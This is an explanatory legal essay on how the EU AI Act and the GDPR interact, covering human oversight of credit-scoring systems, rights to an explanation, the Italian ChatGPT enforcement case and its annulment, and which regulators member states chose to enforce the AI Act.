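Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Serban and colleagues divide this duty into requirements for the system and for the person overseeing it. The system must respond to its operator and have built-in limits that it cannot override. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, resist trusting it too readily, and override its output or stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it.

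If the scoring system clearly shows the main reasons for each score and lets a loan officer overrule it, the provider may have met Article 14 of the AI Act. But an officer who has to get through 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably accept nearly every score. The conformity assessment establishes that the officer can intervene, while Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether anyone actually exercises judgment. Since the SCHUFA ruling, a score can itself count as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

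Article 14 also does not require a person to decide each case. A bank could let the software approve and refuse loans by itself while a trained employee watches for malfunctions and can switch it off. That might well satisfy the AI Act, but Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to the refusals.

Good oversight helps the bank show that its staff really make the decisions. Training records and logs of when officers departed from the score would be useful evidence, although a low rate of disagreement could mean either that officers defer to the system or that it is usually right.

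### Two rights to an explanation

If the bank refuses a woman's application, the GDPR guarantees her the detailed explanation that the Court of Justice described in Dun & Bradstreet only when the decision was solely automated.

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers a refusal by a loan officer who weighed the score. It applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The woman can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

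Serban and colleagues call the GDPR right "similar" to the one in Article 86, but the two differ in when they apply. Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where EU law does not already provide it, so it will probably be used mainly for decisions in which software assists a person. Article 86 gives no right to a new decision or to human review. The explanation also depends on the provider, because a bank can't explain the part played by a score it doesn't understand. According to the guide, the explanation will depend partly on whether the provider met the transparency requirements in Article 13.

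The rules for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027, so anyone refused a loan before then will probably have to rely on the GDPR.

### Objections to combining the two laws

Demetzou's work treats AI Act checks and GDPR risk assessments as complementary. At the November 2022 Brussels roundtable that Michelakaki recorded, industry speakers disagreed, saying it makes no practical sense to read a product-safety law through data protection. They had a point about the conformity assessment, which comes from the rules for machinery, toys and medical devices. It applies even to AI that uses no personal data, and a provider often cannot know how each customer will use its system.

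But the final Act explicitly links the two laws. It requires deployers to use the provider's information in their DPIAs, and providers to declare that systems processing personal data comply with the GDPR. A company that ignored data protection when reading the AI Act would miss these duties. The objection is more useful as a warning not to substitute one assessment for the other.

The cost of complying with both laws is a more serious objection. The European Parliament commissioned a study of the burden that overlapping digital laws create. How often a company faces both sets of duties depends partly on how many Annex III uses also need a DPIA. Rintamäki, Golpayegani and colleagues examine this overlap in *High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act*.

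In the bank's case, the conformity assessment and the DPIA duplicate little of each other. Different companies carry them out, and the provider's work should save the bank some effort. The complaint about duplication is fair for the DPIA and the fundamental rights impact assessment, even though the Act lets the bank build on its DPIA. The bank must carry out both for the same system and the same applicants, and many of the questions are alike.

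National differences could add to the cost. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* notes that DPAs already suggest and accept different DPIA formats, and warns that similar variation in fundamental rights assessments could weaken protection in AI products sold across the single market. Article 27 of the AI Act requires the EU's AI Office to write a template questionnaire for fundamental rights assessments. The Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would replace the national DPIA lists with a single EU list and add a common DPIA template.

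## Whether data protection authorities should oversee AI

The European cases in "The Thin Red Line" support the claim that DPAs already regulate AI through the GDPR. They don't settle whether governments should also put DPAs in charge of enforcing the AI Act, since an authority can apply one law well and still be a poor choice to enforce another. Demetzou has no known public statement on that question, so the arguments about it come from other people.

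### ChatGPT as a test

Most of the article's European cases concern software that scores, ranks or watches people for one purpose. ChatGPT is a harder test of whether DPAs regulate AI because it is a general-purpose product that OpenAI trained largely on text from the public internet.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and ten days later the Italian DPA, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, lists the Garante's conditions for lifting the order. Among other things, OpenAI had to tell the public, including people who had never used ChatGPT, how it trained its models on personal data. It also had to let people correct or erase their data, stop treating its contract with users as the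 legal ground for training, and plan age checks to keep out children under 13. The Garante lifted the order about a month later, after OpenAI announced changes.

Zanfir-Fortuna's *How Data Protection Authorities are De Facto Regulating Generative AI* surveys what other regulators did in the following months. Canada and Brazil opened investigations, Japan issued a warning, and a network of DPAs from 21 Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries began a coordinated action. "De facto regulating" fairly describes what happened in Italy but overstates what happened in most of the other countries. By August 2023 only the Italian and South Korean investigations had led to official enforcement, and South Korea's fine, for failing to report a data breach, was about $3,000.

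In April 2023 the European Data Protection Board, through which the EU's national DPAs coordinate their work, set up a task force on ChatGPT. The task force reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's warnings about unreliable answers helped users but did not satisfy the GDPR's principle of accuracy, according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). PONT Data & Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) notes that these views were preliminary and left each DPA free to reach its own conclusions.

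The Garante reached its decision in November 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million, or 1.58% of the company's 2023 turnover. It found that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal ground for training before the launch, had not explained the training properly, and had no age check. OpenAI had also reported the data breach to the Irish DPA but not to the Garante.

The Garante sent two of the hardest questions to Ireland without deciding them: whether OpenAI's "legitimate interests" could justify training on people's data without their consent, and whether ChatGPT's false statements about people breached the accuracy principle. It considered that it no longer had jurisdiction over either, because OpenAI had by then set up an establishment in Dublin.

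A Rome court went further on 18 March 2026 and annulled the whole decision. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the DPA of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when the Garante first acted, but the Irish DPA recognised its Irish subsidiary as its main establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before then. The court disagreed, PPC Land reports, because a 2019 opinion of the Board requires a DPA to hand over any case in which it has not yet adopted a final decision.

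The court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm note, calls the outcome a procedural defeat for the Garante that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That is true of the fine, but the Irish DPA can still examine the same conduct. The Garante could also appeal, and it is unclear whether it has.

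The fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), so its annulment leaves none. The same analysis credits DPAs with changes they secured without fines. After talks with the Irish DPA in June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. It resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices and better ways to object. X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train Grok after the Irish DPA took it to the High Court.

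The dispute with Meta also led the Irish DPA to ask the Board for a formal view, which the Board gave in December 2024 as Opinion 28/2024. It deals with three main questions:

- **Is a trained model still personal data?** A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of getting personal data out of it, whether by extracting the data directly or by prompting. DPAs must judge this case by case.
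- **Can a developer rely on legitimate interests?** It can if the interest is lawful, the processing is necessary, and people's rights do not outweigh the interest.
- **What if the training was unlawful?** That can make later use of the model unlawful too, unless the model is truly anonymous. A company that deploys somebody else's model should therefore check how the developer trained it.

Data protection authorities (DPAs) do regulate generative AI in the sense that large companies have changed their products because of them. But they have produced much less binding law about it than about automated decisions, where fines and court rulings go back several years. A company can read the European Data Protection Board's opinion and still not know whether a DPA would find its AI training lawful.

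### The case for giving DPAs the AI Act as well

The Board argued for DPA oversight in Statement 3/2024, adopted in July 2024, two weeks before the AI Act entered into force. It recommended that governments name DPAs as market surveillance authorities for high-risk AI in areas such as policing and border control. These authorities enforce the Act's rules on AI systems. *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (poklaszlo, 2024), a post on a Hungarian privacy blog, discusses the recommendation. The Board also asked governments to consider DPAs for most other high-risk uses in Annex III.

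The Board gave three main reasons: DPAs are independent, as the GDPR requires; they have experience with AI; and the public and companies would have a single contact point if a DPA enforced both laws.

There is good evidence that data protection authorities (DPAs) have experience with AI. "Many of our authorities have already enforced AI [cases]," Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, says in TechTarget's *GDPR, EU AI Act will overlap as businesses face enforcement*. Joanna Mazur, a legal scholar at the University of Warsaw, and her colleagues studied DPAs' enforcement records. They found that most DPAs had acted in cases about automated decisions and that DPAs were well suited to overseeing high-risk AI, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *What should be the role of DPAs*. At a 2024 conference, Bertrand du Marais of the French DPA pointed to its work on facial recognition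 and added that the GDPR had taught DPAs about certification, which also matters under the AI Act, the IAPP reported.

These arguments are convincing for software used to assess people, such as a credit-scoring or recruitment system. They are weaker for AI that controls a machine or a power grid, where the main danger is physical. The Board also has a stake in the outcome, since its members are the authorities that would gain the new powers.

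### The case against

In November 2022, well before the Act was final, FPF and the Ada Lovelace Institute held a closed roundtable. Some participants supported DPAs as the main enforcers, while others said DPAs should not be the sole or main enforcers. Michelakaki doesn't name the speakers, who came from the European Parliament, civil society, industry and DPAs.

Some experts there said that DPAs often lack the resources and expertise to deal with AI systems. Portugal's DPA, which handled the online exam case, shows how serious the shortage can be. In 2025 it opened 3,201 cases and imposed two fines totalling €47,000, according to PPC Land. But a new regulator would also need money and specialists. The European Commission's unit for evaluating the most advanced models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The shortage is a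 reason to fund whichever body gets the job, and it counts against DPAs only if governments would pay for a new agency but not for a larger DPA.

Participants also advised against letting each country choose its own authority, because regulators would then take different approaches. Some wanted the EU itself to enforce the rules, though they did not rule out a role for DPAs. The ChatGPT cases partly support this argument. Several national DPAs investigated the same product, only one reached a final decision, and a court then held that it was the wrong one. But splitting the work among national telecoms or consumer regulators would not avoid the problem, because the AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's one-stop shop.

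### What the Act decided

The final Act divides the work among several kinds of authority:

- **Policing, migration, justice and democracy.** Article 74(8) requires each country to choose either its DPA or another body that meets the same conditions, including independence, for high-risk systems in these areas.
- **EU institutions.** The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the sole authority, under the provisions that Parisini (2025), in *AI Act Preparedness at EDPS & EUIs*, sets out.
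- **Banks and insurers.** The national financial supervisor normally oversees their high-risk AI.
- **General-purpose models.** The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises the models themselves.
- **Most other AI systems.** Each country decides for itself.

In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026), speaking as head of the EDPS, told members of the European Parliament that many early commentators took the choice of the EDPS as a hint to national governments to choose their own data protection authorities. He said governments had chosen differently, mainly because of the scope of the market they had to supervise. The EDPS supervises a few dozen public bodies, while a national authority may have to deal with products ranging from toys to hiring software.

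A DPA that takes on the AI Act would also have to decide how its AI Act and data protection staff share information, because what it learns while checking a product may be evidence of a GDPR breach. The EDPS is considering this question and has set up an AI Act unit that is independent of its data protection staff.

DPAs keep all their GDPR powers even if they have no role in enforcing the AI Act. A DPA may also be one of its country's listed "fundamental rights authorities", which can demand the documents that the Act requires companies to keep on high-risk systems. Hungary lists only its DPA, while Latvia lists only its ombudsman.

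The bank in the earlier example would therefore usually answer to two regulators. A woman who thinks its software unfairly rejected her loan application could complain to the DPA under the GDPR and, once the high-risk rules apply, to the financial supervisor under the AI Act. She would not have the single contact point the Board envisaged, even in a country that gives its DPA a large role.

### What member states chose

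EU governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and most were late. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) reports that 21 of the 27 had not yet submitted an implementing law a week before the deadline. Some, but not all, of the plans public by then gave DPAs a role.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that maintains a guide to the Act, counted again on 17 June 2026. Nine countries had designated both a market surveillance authority and a "notifying authority", which approves the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems. Twelve had done so only in part, and six had designated neither.

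Its table names a DPA as a market surveillance authority in five countries. Denmark and Malta had already given their DPAs this role alongside a lead digital agency. Draft laws would do the same in three others:

| Country | Role of the DPA in the draft law |
|---|---|
| Luxembourg | Main authority and single point of contact |
| Netherlands | One of ten authorities, sharing the coordinating role |
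| Slovakia | Authority for particular sectors |

Five is a minimum, because the table omits some authorities in countries that divide the work among many bodies, such as Ireland, which has 15. But few governments have put a DPA in overall charge. Lithuania and Cyprus chose communications regulators. Italy chose its National Cybersecurity Agency, even though its DPA, the Garante, had gone further against ChatGPT than any other in Europe. Hungary appointed a government minister, who probably couldn't meet the independence conditions of Article 74(8) for police systems, so another body would have to oversee those.

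Since June, Germany has named its Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, as its central authority for AI, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*. The article argues that DPAs will usually matter more than the agency to companies that use AI, which is plausible at least until the Annex III duties begin in December 2027.

Denmark's position is less clear than the table suggests. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (August 2026) reported that the country had still not appointed a national supervisor, a year after the law in the table took effect. The table and the article may concern different parts of the Act.

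*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), published on 1 September, has the most recent count of bodies with duties under the Act. It finds 72 across the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, including 41 market surveillance authorities. Two thirds of the countries spread the work across existing regulators. How it classifies countries needs some caution, since it lists the Netherlands as centralised under its DPA, whereas the Dutch draft law names ten authorities.

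### DPAs and the AI Office

The AI Omnibus proposal of November 2025 proposed moving more supervision to Brussels. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a European Parliament research note, the AI Office would supervise AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, as well as systems based on a general-purpose model from the same company, such as ChatGPT. The note describes the proposal, so it does not establish how much of this was kept in the adopted law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

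The AI Office clearly has powers over the models themselves. It has been able to enforce the rules on them since 2 August 2026, and it sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

A data protection authority (DPA) and the AI Office may investigate the same company over the same training data. In July 2026, Mazur pointed out in *The role of data protection authorities in the enforcement regime* that nothing in the AI Act directly ensures that DPAs and the AI Office tell each other when they open a case about a general-purpose model. The Irish DPA could be deciding whether a developer trained a model lawfully while the AI Office assesses how the same developer documented its training data, without either having told the other. Mazur warned that they could reach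 inconsistent decisions.

Without a specific rule, cooperation may depend heavily on the principle of sincere cooperation, a general duty in the EU treaties. In 2023 the Court of Justice relied on this duty when it held that Germany's competition authority had to consult the responsible DPAs before judging whether Meta complied with the GDPR. But the duty leaves courts to decide much of what it requires, and a company could spend years disputing how it applied in its case.

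Mazur suggests that the law should instead oblige DPAs and the AI Office to notify each other of such cases. This would take few resources and would not require governments to agree on who should enforce the AI Act. It would be most useful where a DPA has no formal role under the Act, but it would not settle which view prevails if the two disagree. According to Wiewiórowski, the Board and the Commission are also writing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. Guidelines can reduce disagreements, but they cannot create a notification duty that is missing from the Act.
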